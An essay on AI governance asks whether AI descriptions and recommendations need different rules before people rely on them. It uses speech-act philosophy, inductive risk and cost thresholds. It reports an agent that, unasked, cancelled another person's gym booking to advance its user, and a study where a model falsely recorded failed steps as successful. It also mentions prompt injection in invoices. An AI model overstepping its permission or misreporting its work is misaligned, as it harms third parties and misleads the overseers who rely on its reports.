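# Should AI outputs that describe the world be governed differently from outputs that recommend action?

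## Descriptions, recommendations and the rules for relying on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe the world, for example by reporting that a scan shows a tumour, and recommend action, for example by advising surgery. Most organisations set some condition that an output must meet before anyone relies on it. A second specialist may have to read the scan, a program may have to compare a figure with a database, or a manager may have to sign. One question in AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and technical controls under which people build and use AI, is whether that condition should depend on the kind of output. The idea of treating the two kinds separately predates AI. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, finds it in organisation theory since the 1940s, which separates gathering information from the authority to decide, and in Bayesian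 decision theory, which separates working out what is probably true from choosing what to do about it.

### One invoice, four kinds of output

Take an accounts department that runs its incoming invoices through an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. An invoice from a regular supplier arrives by email. The agent reads it, reports the supplier's bank account, advises the department to pay and, if somebody has given it the permission, makes the payment. All of this takes a few seconds. Nothing about the set-up is exotic. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, a framework for using agents in small and medium-sized companies, put the extraction of invoice data among the simple places to start, with checking the invoice against the purchase order and the goods receipt one step further on. (They count autonomous high-value payments among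 the things not to start with.)

A *description* is an output that says how things are, were or will be, and is wrong if the world is otherwise. Forecasts are descriptions too ("this supplier will be insolvent by spring"). The narrowest descriptions are *extractions*, which copy or classify what a source contains. "The account number printed on this invoice is X" is an extraction, and anyone with the invoice on screen can check it. "The supplier's account number is X" is a claim about the supplier, which the invoice can't settle. The two statements are hard to tell apart in practice because both tend to end up as the same digits in the same database field.

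Criminals exploit the difference between copying a document accurately and describing the world accurately. In business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses by email as a supplier or colleague, a common move is to send a genuine-looking invoice with new bank details. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts losses from this type of fraud at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud. An agent that copies the thief's account number digit for digit has extracted it perfectly, but if it then reports the number as the supplier's, its description is false. Reading the invoice more accurately can't prevent this error. A person or program has to check another source, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file. The thief may also hide instructions to the agent in the invoice, an attack known as prompt injection.

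"Pay this invoice" is a *recommendation*, an output that says what someone should do. It depends on the account number, but also on whether the goods arrived, whether the company disputes the price, and whether it would rather keep its cash until the due date. The advice may be poor even if every fact behind it is right, because it ranks the supplier's goodwill above the month's cash balance and the finance director would not. The transfer is an *action*, a change that the system makes in the world. An employee can correct a wrong database entry if nobody has used it yet, but may be unable to reverse a completed transfer.

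The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what the EU's main AI law covers, sort outputs similarly, into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. These categories match the four kinds above only loosely. "Content" includes any text that a model writes, and a single email to the finance director can contain an extraction, a forecast and advice. The Commission uses "decision" to mean a conclusion or choice that takes effect without human intervention, so the term can cover both the approval and the transfer.

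### Promotion

An account number in an agent's working notes doesn't affect payments until people or programs rely on it. *Promotion* means giving an output a status that people or programs rely on, as when a draft becomes a recorded fact or advice becomes an executed order. A *promotion rule* is the condition the output must meet first. The account number is promoted when it moves from the agent's notes to the supplier file, which the company uses for the bank details of every later payment. Advice to make a payment is promoted, even if its wording stays the same, when a manager approves it or a program turns it into a payment order without anyone's approval. The European Commission says that recommendations a system applies automatically "become decisions".

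Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask whether governance should apply to generated information when a system creates it, when the system stores it, or only when someone relies on it, passes it on or acts on it. They conclude that creation is enough for copyright and defamation, while accountability depends on action, but they leave the general question open. The case for looking at reliance is mostly practical, since a system may generate millions of outputs a day and most of them go unused.

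Promotion also changes how later readers understand a statement. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but less often the step in between, and that people then read status words too broadly, taking "accepted" to mean "true". In the supplier file, "validated" may have meant only that the number had the right count of digits, but a colleague who sees the word six months later will probably assume that somebody rang the supplier. Provenance, the record of where a statement came from and what has happened to it since, helps only partly, because a check on a record's form cannot show whether its content is true. Brandes ran an automatic format check on 164 variants of three made-up decision records, each variant with a single planted defect. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required property and none of the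 others, and it also accepted a record with the claim, the rule and the limits left blank. Brandes designed the defects, so the result does not estimate how real records fare.

For a long time, a person usually decided whether to act on what software produced. Software read the invoice, and a clerk looked at the result and keyed in the payment. The clerk's glance served as a rule for relying on the output, even where nobody had written one down. By late 2026 the same models answer questions and operate software. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe AI as moving from chatbots that answer questions one step at a time towards agents that receive a goal and determine how to achieve it. In their most ordinary example, taken from ABC News, an Australian man asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the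 booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, and so moved its user to third. He immediately asked it to reverse the change, but it couldn't. One press story isn't evidence of how often such things happen. Still, the man had asked a question, and the agent took an irreversible action without giving him a chance to refuse.

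Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) point out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of these systems, that once a model can modify files or run code, a hallucination (a falsehood generated as if it were fact) can become a concrete failure rather than just incorrect text. People also see less of what the model produces. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The accounts department sets the goal of paying genuine invoices on time. The agent chooses which records to consult, and people may never see most of the descriptions on which the payment is based.

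In larger set-ups, agents rely on one another's findings. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, simulated a business at the software company SAP with up to 200 specialist agents, where agents later in a plan often need identifiers that earlier agents found. In one of the two designs they tested, a language model reviews each reply and either continues the plan, asks again with an amended message, or interrupts the plan. This amounts to a promotion rule, and as they describe it, the same rule applies whether the reply is an order number or a proposed remedy.

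An AI's description can lead to wrong actions when it is passed on unchecked. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, studied small "decision models", which choose among fixed options such as stop, continue or buy. Such a model receives the agent's written record of what it has done and an observation of the current state. In the test cases, a step had failed and the observation showed the failure, but the record listed it as successful. Across four models and three settings (phone screens, simulated household tasks and a shopping site), the models went ahead in 53 to 100% of cases as if the step had worked. On the shopping site, they bought the product even though the page showed that the required options had not been selected.

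Those false records came from templates, so the researchers also had a language model write the summaries for failed steps on phones while showing it the unchanged screen. It reported success in 78 of 200 cases. Three decision models declared the task complete 77, 94 and 80% of the time after a false summary, compared with 26, 48 and 27% after an accurate one. Because the failures were staged, these figures measure the effect of a false record, not how common false records are. The models also clearly declared tasks complete too readily even after accurate summaries. Still, the summaries contained no recommendations, and a false description of what had happened was enough to produce the wrong action.

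### The question and three answers

Even if relying on "the account number is X" should require different evidence from relying on "pay this invoice", separate rules might not reduce harm. Busy staff might approve both without checking, or a thief might target whichever check is weaker. A department that adds a new check on account numbers will probably lose less to fraud, but perhaps only because it is checking more. A fair comparison between one rule and two would give both arrangements the same staff time, and would count the genuine invoices delayed by checks as well as the money stolen.

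One answer is to have separate rules for each kind of output. The best reason for it is that a description and a recommendation can go wrong independently, so a check that catches errors in the one may let through errors in the other. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI that supports human decisions, notes that a system may get all the facts right and still evaluate them differently from its user. Dixon builds the separation into a model of how organisations delegate. The AI system delivers evidence (probabilities about the state of the world), a candidate recommendation and a report of its own confidence, and Dixon warns against collapsing these into a single measure of trust. The evidence informs the organisation's beliefs, while the recommendation receives a weight:

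u_exec = α · u_AI + (1 − α) · u_ref

Here u_AI is the AI's recommendation, u_ref is the recommendation of an independently validated process, u_exec is what the organisation carries out, and α, between 0 and 1, is the AI's authority at that moment. This works for an investor, who can buy half as many shares as the AI suggests. It works less well for an invoice, because paying half the sum into a doubtful account is not cautious. In an accounts department, separate rules would more likely require a source independent of the invoice to confirm the account number, and someone with the authority to spend the money to approve the payment. Taken further, the same idea leads to systems that never act, such as an oracle, which only answers questions, or tool AI, which works out and displays options but leaves people to carry them out.

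Others would base the rule on consequences, whatever the kind of output. A false account number and bad advice to pay can send the same money to the same thief, so checks should be stricter when the possible loss is larger or harder to undo. The EU's law broadly takes this approach. According to the European Commission, it places duties on the systems that pose the most significant risks to fundamental rights and freedoms, and the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under it. Koch and Wellbrock sort agents by what they can change: some only read and draft, some prepare a booking for a person to confirm, and some settle narrowly defined standard cases alone and escalate every deviation. Darapaneni and colleagues fall between the two camps. They insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are distinct, and want governance to intensify with each step, which in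 effect uses the kind of output as a proxy for how close it is to causing harm. The experiments by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues complicate this approach, because the error entered at the first step, where governance would be lightest. Consequences are also hard to know in advance, since an account number added to the supplier file with a bill for printer paper may be used a year later for the largest payment the company makes.

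Sceptics argue that nobody can separate descriptions from recommendations well enough to base rules on the difference. Their strongest reason is that choosing what to report, in which words and with how much certainty, already influences the decision, so a system can recommend while appearing only to describe. "This invoice is overdue and the supplier has begun to charge interest" contains no advice, but most people in an accounts department would read it as an instruction to pay. Zeiser, who relies on the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive systems, concedes that descriptive systems are not value-free either. A sceptic may still want strict rules for paying invoices, but objects to rules that depend on whether an output is labelled a description or a recommendation, because the system's designer can get the department to make the same payment by rewording the output.

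## How to tell a description from a recommendation

Answering the sceptics requires a test that sorts outputs the same way whoever applies it. An output's wording alone may not be enough to classify it, as with the overdue invoice. Philosophers have worked on the same problem in human speech since the 1950s, and most of the tests a rule-maker might try come from their work.

### The shopping list

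The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the man's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in shopping, and changing the word on the list would not fix it. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the record is wrong and should be changed.

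In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Searle called this difference *direction of fit*. The detective's words have to fit the world, while the shopper has to make the world fit the words. Searle used direction of fit, along with the point of an utterance and the state of mind it expresses, to sort speech into five classes. Representatives, such as reports and predictions, commit the speaker to something being the case. Directives, which include advising as well as ordering and begging, are attempts to get the hearer to do something. Commissives, such as promises, commit the speaker to doing something. Expressives, such as thanks, have no direction of fit, and declarations, such as "you're fired", make what they state true. Descriptions and recommendations by AI systems correspond fairly closely to representatives and directives.

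Readers can't tell the direction of fit from the words alone, because the two shopping lists can be identical. A line in a payments file that gives a supplier, an amount and a date may record a transfer or order one, and the program that receives it needs other information to distinguish the two.

Recommendations also fit the scheme less well than orders do. If an employee ignores an order to pay, the employee is at fault, but if the finance director ignores an agent's advice to pay, the advice may have been bad. In *How to Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures from 1955, Austin points out that someone can advise a friend sincerely and in proper form to do something that is not in the friend's interest. A department that measured advice by how often its staff followed it would therefore learn how obedient they were but little about whether the advice was good.

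Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, calls direction of fit a hopeless idea. Frost argues that beliefs don't aim at truth in the way that intentions aim at success, so no single relation runs one way in beliefs and the other way in intentions. Frost reads Anscombe as writing instead about the difference between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance. The objection targets theories of the mind, and it probably doesn't undermine rules for AI outputs. Those rules depend only on the practical question of whether one would correct the record or somebody's conduct after a mismatch.

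### Statements that also do something

Austin began the lectures by sharply distinguishing utterances that state something, which are true or false, from utterances that do something, such as promising or betting. A bet can fail because nobody takes it up, but it can't be false. He then looked for a reliable grammatical mark of the difference and couldn't find one. "I should turn to the right if I were you" is advice, though it contains no command. "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a description of the scenery, and the hearer may be unable to tell which. When a speaker performs one act by way of another, philosophers call it an *indirect speech act*. The usual example is "Can you reach the salt?", which is literally a question about ability but is used to ask for the salt. In an accounts department, "This invoice is overdue" is likewise a description used to ask for action.

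Later in the lectures Austin gave up the sharp distinction. A warning that the bull is about to charge can be mistaken, just as a statement can. Statements can also fail in ways that seemed peculiar to orders and promises. For example, someone who cannot see into the next room can guess how many people are there but is in no position to state it. Even truth seems to depend on purpose, since "France is hexagonal" is good enough for a general but not for a geographer. Austin adds that descriptions are selective and given for a purpose, so it can be fair to criticise one for what it leaves out.

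This helps the sceptic less than one might expect, because Austin gave up the belief that every sentence is purely a statement or purely a deed, but still thought that estimating and advising were different acts. He went on to propose five new classes, and one of the boundaries between them is close to the boundary between description and recommendation. Estimating, diagnosing and ranking deliver a finding based on evidence, while advising and recommending belong to a class in which the speaker decides or urges that something should happen. He expected the classes to overlap, and he allowed that a finding may concern value as well as fact.

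Some utterances are both a factual claim and a decision. Searle gives the example of an umpire calling a player out. We can ask whether the player really was out, but the call settles the matter for the game unless someone overturns it on appeal. Institutions need such calls because they have to stop arguing about the facts before they can take the next step. Promotion gives an AI's description a similar force. Once an account number is in the supplier file, it counts as the supplier's number for Friday's payments, whether or not it is correct.

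Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, identifies signals that describe the world and direct action at the same time. A hen's food call describes, because it works properly only if there is food where she is calling, and it directs, because its purpose is to bring the chicks to the food. The call presumably moves the chicks directly, without their having to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat and conclude that they should walk over. Millikan argues that such a signal is more primitive than a description joined to an instruction, because an animal can't use a bare fact unless it can also represent goals and reason from the two together. A parent's "we don't eat peas with our fingers" likewise both reports a custom and imposes it.

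Whether a fraud score only describes a transfer or also directs action depends on what receives it. If a system automatically blocks any transfer that scores above 0.9, the score does both. If the score goes to an investigator who can phone the supplier, ask a colleague or do nothing, it is a description, which she combines with her own aims to decide what to do.

Philosophers disagree about how many representations both describe and direct. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple signals do both, then theories like Millikan's, which explain what a signal means through its biological function, imply that every representation does. The category would then be useless for sorting representations. Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition for calling an internal state directive. The state must make a specific causal contribution to bringing about an outcome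 and be separable from any particular behaviour. A bare trigger for one fixed response would presumably fail. The dispute gives rule-makers a reason not to define recommendations as outputs that influence behaviour, since every useful description does that.

### Four tests

The *grammar test* follows Austin's first approach. An output is a recommendation if it contains a command to the recipient, or applies a word such as "should", "recommend" or "advise" to something the recipient could do. Otherwise it is a description.

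The *scoring test* comes from the detective's list. An output is a description if someone who knew all the relevant facts, including later events, could score its accuracy without knowing anything about what people want beyond what the output itself states. Otherwise it is a recommendation. Forecasts count as descriptions under this test. Nobody can mark a single "70% likely" as wrong, but if a system has said it a thousand times, about 700 of the events should have happened. Searle proposes a similar test, which asks whether one can literally call an utterance true or false, but warns that this is neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition.

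Under the *purpose test*, an output is a recommendation if the people who built, trained or installed the system did so to get its recipients to make a particular choice. This draws on Millikan's idea that a signal is directive because of what it exists to do.

The *uptake test* classifies an output by how recipients respond to it, as in the chick example. It is a recommendation if, in practice, they respond with the same action each time without consulting anything else.

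### Five hard cases

Everything except the grammar test depends on details that the output doesn't show, so the cases below come with invented ones.

- A hospital's system marks a patient's record "high violence risk", which means that a model puts the chance of an assault during the stay above 20%. The hospital introduced the flag so that staff would call a guard, and they always do.
- A recruiter receives a list of job applicants in order of "suitability". The vendor designed it to pick the people to interview, but the recruiter reads every application anyway.
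- A clinic tells patients that treatment A gives 80% survival over five years and treatment B 60%. It bought the model so that patients could make up their own minds, and nearly all of them choose A on the spot.
- A search engine summarises reviews of accounting software. The company trained the summariser to increase purchases of the products it mentions first, but the reader goes on to compare several others.
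- A model estimates that 85% of cancer specialists would prescribe chemotherapy for a certain patient. The hospital bought it to bring treatment into line with common practice, but its doctors discuss each case and often decide otherwise.

| Output | Grammar | Scoring | Purpose | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence-risk flag | Description | Description | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| Ranked applicants | Description | Recommendation | Recommendation | Description |
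| Survival under A and B | Description | Description | Description | Recommendation |
| Search summary | Description | Description, sentence by sentence | Recommendation | Description |
| Predicted expert choice | Description | Description | Recommendation | Description |

None of the five outputs in the table gets the same classification from all four tests. The grammar test classifies all five as descriptions, and a developer could make most other outputs count as descriptions by deleting the word "should". The test also misclassifies some descriptions as recommendations. A "remittance advice" is a note reporting that a payment has been made, and "most reviewers recommend this product" is a claim about reviewers.

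The violence flag passes the scoring test only because the hospital has defined "high". With no figure behind it, nobody could say afterwards whether the flag had been right, and even the figure of 20% reflects somebody's view of how many needless guards are worth one prevented assault. Zeiser classes similar scores, for the risk that an offender will reoffend, as descriptive because they don't explicitly recommend anything. But Zeiser also separates two ways of using an output. A person may take it as evidence on whether something is true, and then decide what to do, or may read it as an overall verdict on what to do. Staff who call a guard at every flag are doing the latter, whatever its designers had in mind. (Researchers have compared a flag of this kind with explicit advice in an experiment.)

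The problem with the ranked list is the word "suitability", because applicants have no correct order until the employer says what makes a good employee. The recruiter in Zeiser's example cares about skills, team spirit and the diversity of the staff, and can't see how the tool weighs experience against education. If the vendor relabelled the column "predicted sales in the first year", the list would become a description under the scoring test, though it might have the same names in the same order. The new label would still matter, because the employer could then compare the predictions with actual sales and ask whether sales are what it wants.

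Each sentence of the search summary may be accurate, but judging which of 400 reviews deserved a mention requires knowing what the reader needs. The scoring test, applied one sentence at a time, can't assess that choice. The purpose test does cover how the summariser was trained, provided someone outside the company can find that out.

Predictions of what experts would do are probably the hardest case for the scoring test. Zeiser describes a neural network that predicts which therapy clinicians will choose for a breast cancer patient, using the patient's profile and other physicians' past decisions. It gives each option a probability, and its developers wrote that physicians can interpret these probabilities as "recommendation scores". The probabilities are easy to score as forecasts, but a good score shows only that the network predicts physicians' choices well. If physicians treat too aggressively,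 an accurate network will give aggressive treatment a high probability. Almost any advice can be reworded as a prediction of this kind. "Pay this invoice" becomes "an experienced accountant would pay this invoice", which can be checked by asking experienced accountants, even though the department wanted to know whether it ought to pay.

### From a table of probabilities to a best action

The survival figures are a description by three tests out of four, and yet nearly every patient in the example does the same thing on hearing them. Suppose that a system lists every available action *a* and gives the probability P(*o* | *a*) of each outcome *o* if the recipient takes that action. Suppose also that the recipient's goal is known, in the sense that a number u(*o*) states how good each outcome is for that person. The standard rule in decision theory values each action by its expected utility,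 which is the average goodness of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o

The best action is the one with the highest total. Unless two actions tie, anyone who has the table and the goal can work out the recommendation without being told.

Invented figures for the two treatments show what each part contributes.

| | Full recovery | Survival with lasting disability | Death |
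|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Treatment B | 55% | 5% | 40% |

If full recovery is worth 1, death 0, and survival with disability a value *q* that depends on the patient, then treatment A is worth 0.30 + 0.50*q* and treatment B 0.55 + 0.05*q*. A is therefore better whenever *q* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. A is the better choice for a patient who puts *q* at 0.8 (0.70 against 0.59), and B for one who puts it at 0.4 (0.57 against 0.50). Both can use the same table. The summary "A gives 80% survival and B 60%" has correct numbers, but it adds the two kinds of survival together, which amounts to setting *q* at 1, as if every patient cared only about staying alive.

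The derivation requires a table that includes every option and every outcome that matters to the patient, with probabilities for what would happen if the doctor gave each treatment. If doctors have mostly given A to healthier patients, the hospital's records will make A look better than it is. Few real systems supply such a table, and few people could put a number on *q*.

Still, where everyone knows the goal, a company holds back very little by leaving out the recommendation. It can sell a product that "only describes", and the customer can add one line of code that picks the action with the highest total. Zeiser notes that designers can also attach a suggested action to each of a model's predictions, which means the designers have supplied the goal. Even so, the probabilities and the goal need different checks. Statisticians can compare the probabilities with what happened to earlier patients,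 but only the patient can say whether *q* is 0.8 or 0.4, and no amount of survival data would reveal it.

### Which test a rule-maker could use

The scoring test is the most useful of the four for sorting outputs in advance. A rule-maker can apply it to an output's wording and the definitions behind that wording, without finding out what the designers intended or waiting to see how people behave. Applying the test also identifies the check a description needs, because the rule-maker has to name the record that would show the output to be wrong. Advice that states its goal passes as a description, because a statement such as "for a patient who cares only about survival, A is better" is true or false. A rule-maker may well welcome this, since it gives developers a reason to state the goals behind their systems' advice. The test remains weak on omissions and on predictions of what experts would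 choose, and the rule-maker has to apply it separately to each statement in a mixed output such as an email.

The uptake test classifies the violence flag as a recommendation because the flag always brings a guard. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly when it treated a credit score as a decision. But the test works only after people have started to use a system, and its classification of the same output may change when a department loses half its staff. Agreement rates alone can mislead, because people who carefully check an accurate system will also agree with it nearly every time. Better evidence would be whether they opened any other document before acting and how often they departed from the output when it was wrong.

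A regulator that can demand internal documents could use the purpose test, which may be the only test that works for the search summary. But the people who train a model may have different purposes from those who install it. The hospital's flag, for example, could come from a model whose developers cared only about accuracy. A general-purpose language model has no single purpose. The test also misses systems that steer people by accident.

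Grammar is worth keeping as a test because a program can scan millions of outputs for commands with little computation. An accounts department could treat any output that contains "pay this" as a recommendation, as long as it doesn't assume that outputs without such words are only descriptions.

A rule-maker would probably combine scoring with uptake, using scoring to decide what evidence a statement needs before anyone relies on it. Under the uptake test, a description that people or programs act on automatically would also have to meet the conditions for a recommendation. For example, if a program pays whatever account is in the supplier file, a new account number would need a manager's approval as well as an independent check, even though no output recommended a payment.

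## Value judgements inside descriptions

The hospital's violence flag counts as a description under the scoring test, but it depends on somebody's choice of 20% as the cut-off for "high". Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether scientists can keep such choices out of their findings. If they can't, a rule that tests descriptions only for accuracy will leave some value judgements unexamined.

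### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
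4. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with checking that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would demand more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill somebody. Statistical conventions don't remove the choice of how much confidence to demand. At the common 5% significance level, a test will report an effect in about one in twenty cases where none exists. Rudner quotes an admission in a textbook of the time that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

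Rudner's argument applies even to a perfectly impartial scientist, who would still have to decide when the evidence was sufficient. Rudner sets aside the familiar points that scientists have prejudices and that values influence which problems they study, because a defender of neutral science can reply that neither belongs to scientific method.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) finds that scientists take this risk well before they reach a final verdict, including when they classify their data. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. American regulators relied heavily on the count of liver tumours in the female rats. Pathologists re-examined the slides for the US Environmental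 Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the number of rats with tumours changed. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree and resorted to majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their recount.

A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide cancerous protects the public but risks needless regulation. Calling them all harmless makes needless regulation less likely, at some risk to public health. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would help if doubtful slides were spread evenly across the dose groups, but in this study of rats exposed to dioxin, most came from the higher-dose groups. Those doses also visibly damaged the liver, so an expert could tell which rats had received the most dioxin.

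Douglas argues that values matter only in deciding which mistake to risk when a slide is unclear. They can't count as evidence, so the expense of regulating dioxin is no reason to believe that a growth is benign.

### The cost ratio behind a threshold

Decision theory makes Rudner's third premise exact. Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that a patient has cancer and shows "high risk" whenever *p* is above some threshold. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless biopsy, and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct results cost nothing. Raising the flag is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · c_FP. Leaving it off is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p · c_FN. The flag is the cheaper choice when

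(1 − p) · c_FP < p · c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct results may also have costs. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both doesn't change the threshold.

Anyone who knows the threshold *t* can also rearrange the formula to find the ratio: c_FN / c_FP = (1 − t) / t.

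| Threshold | How many times worse than a false alarm the flag treats a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Setting a flag at 0.1 therefore means counting a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, though the doctor's screen shows only "high risk". Setting the hospital's violence flag at 0.2 means counting a missed assault as four times as bad as a needless call to a guard. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use 0.5, so a developer who never compares the two mistakes still builds a system that gives them equal weight.

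The threshold implies this ratio even if nobody believed in it. A hospital may have chosen 0.2 because a lower threshold would have had its guards responding to alerts all night. That is a sensible reason, but the choice still assigns a weight to a missed assault, probably one that nobody discussed.

Reasonable people also disagree about the ratio. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. A patient with school-age children may want a lower threshold, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may want a higher one. But Vickers and his co-authors would think it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before having a biopsy. A man whose risk is 15% might regard a missed cancer as only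 four times as bad as a needless biopsy. His threshold is then 20%, so he should decline the biopsy, but a flag set at 10% marks him "high risk". The doctor can't correct for this from the screen, which shows the same flag for a risk of 15% as for one of 90%.

Thresholds can also go out of date while the risks stay the same. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. It is worth taking only above a 10% risk of heart attack, where the reduction in risk is greater than 1%. If a new drug cuts the risk by a fifth, with the same side effects, the threshold falls to 5%. A screen that still marks patients "high risk" at 10% now leaves out people who ought to consider treatment, even though the model's probabilities are as accurate as before.

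### Reporting the probability instead

One way to avoid this value judgement is to report the probability instead of a flag. Jeffrey (1956) defended this approach for science in general in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a view about how bad an error would be, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician about to inoculate a child should demand more certainty than a veterinarian treating a pet monkey, so no single verdict suits both, and always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the veterinarian. But the scientist can give both of them the same probability, and each can then decide according to how bad a mistake would be.

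This works for an AI system if its probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the patients it puts at 15%, about 15% turn out to have the disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that users of a calibrated classifier know how to move the threshold when the consequences of errors change or the disease becomes more common. Ranking patients correctly isn't enough. Vickers and colleagues observe that if a fault divided every probability by ten, the ranking would be unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and turn down the biopsy. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) applies the same threshold formula to fraud and compliance checks in business software, and also makes calibration a condition of using it.

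Jeffrey proposed that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them, but Rudner had answered this proposal three years earlier. He argued that anyone who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so must have judged the evidence strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. This does not fully answer Rudner, since a scientist still has to write down some number. Jeffrey counted the objection among the strongest against his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it. He maintained only that they could not save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

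Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by making weaker claims. An adviser who can't defend a precise probability can give a range, say that a result is possible, or state what follows from a certain assumption. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gives its authors. It sets out how to state a finding in each of six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution. Douglas had objected in a 2009 book that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that treating it as good enough is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a statement until it is as secure as "Africa is larger than Australia", so that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error. He wants elected bodies to decide how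 much risk a society takes, and doesn't want experts to settle it for them by the way they phrase their findings.

Very safe statements may be of little use. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, an article on scientific claims in public debate, gives the example of a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5 and 15 °C over the next century. That is almost certainly true, but too vague to help a government plan a sea wall. Someone therefore has to decide how much certainty to give up for a more informative statement. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can settle such trade-offs. Steele similarly argues, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that science advisers must make value judgements for pragmatic reasons. According to Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, most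 specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science.

### What survives for a calibrated AI

Jeffrey's proposal may suit some AI systems better than it suited the scientists he wrote about. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a philosophical chapter, concludes that the proposal can succeed where choices of method add little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported uncertainties. A model that has scored 50,000 scans comes closer to meeting the first condition than a chemist giving an opinion on one new compound, because a hospital can compare the model's probabilities with what happened to the patients.

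Rudner's regress remains, since somebody still has to accept the claim "this model is calibrated" on evidence that may be insufficient. But the hospital can accept it once for a model, before using it, and openly discuss how much testing is needed given the possible harm. Conclusions about what AI can predict at all carry a similar risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge that tested how well models predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make public policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are easy could lead governments to waste money on algorithms.

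Some value judgements remain inside the probability, because a model learns from cases that people have already classified. If a developer trained one model on the 1978 reading of the rat livers and another on the 1990 reading, each could be perfectly calibrated against its own labels, yet they would give different probabilities of cancer for the same slide. A calibration test can't detect the pathologists' choice about doubtful slides, because it treats their classifications as the truth. For the violence flag, the hospital must similarly first decide whether an "assault" includes a patient with dementia pushing away a nurse's hand.

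Good calibration overall can also hide large errors for some people. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 15% risk. The true rate is 12% among 900 of them and 42% among the other 100, who belong to a minority the developers rarely saw in their data. That makes 108 and 42 cases, or 150 in all, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. Testing the groups separately would expose the problem, but someone has to decide which groups to test, and that is partly a decision about for which groups errors matter.

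A developer can also choose to calibrate a model at just one threshold, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes is enough for sorting cases above and below it. If the developer chose the threshold that Jeffrey's physician uses, the model would serve her, but Jeffrey's veterinarian, who has a different threshold, shouldn't trust the number it gave him.

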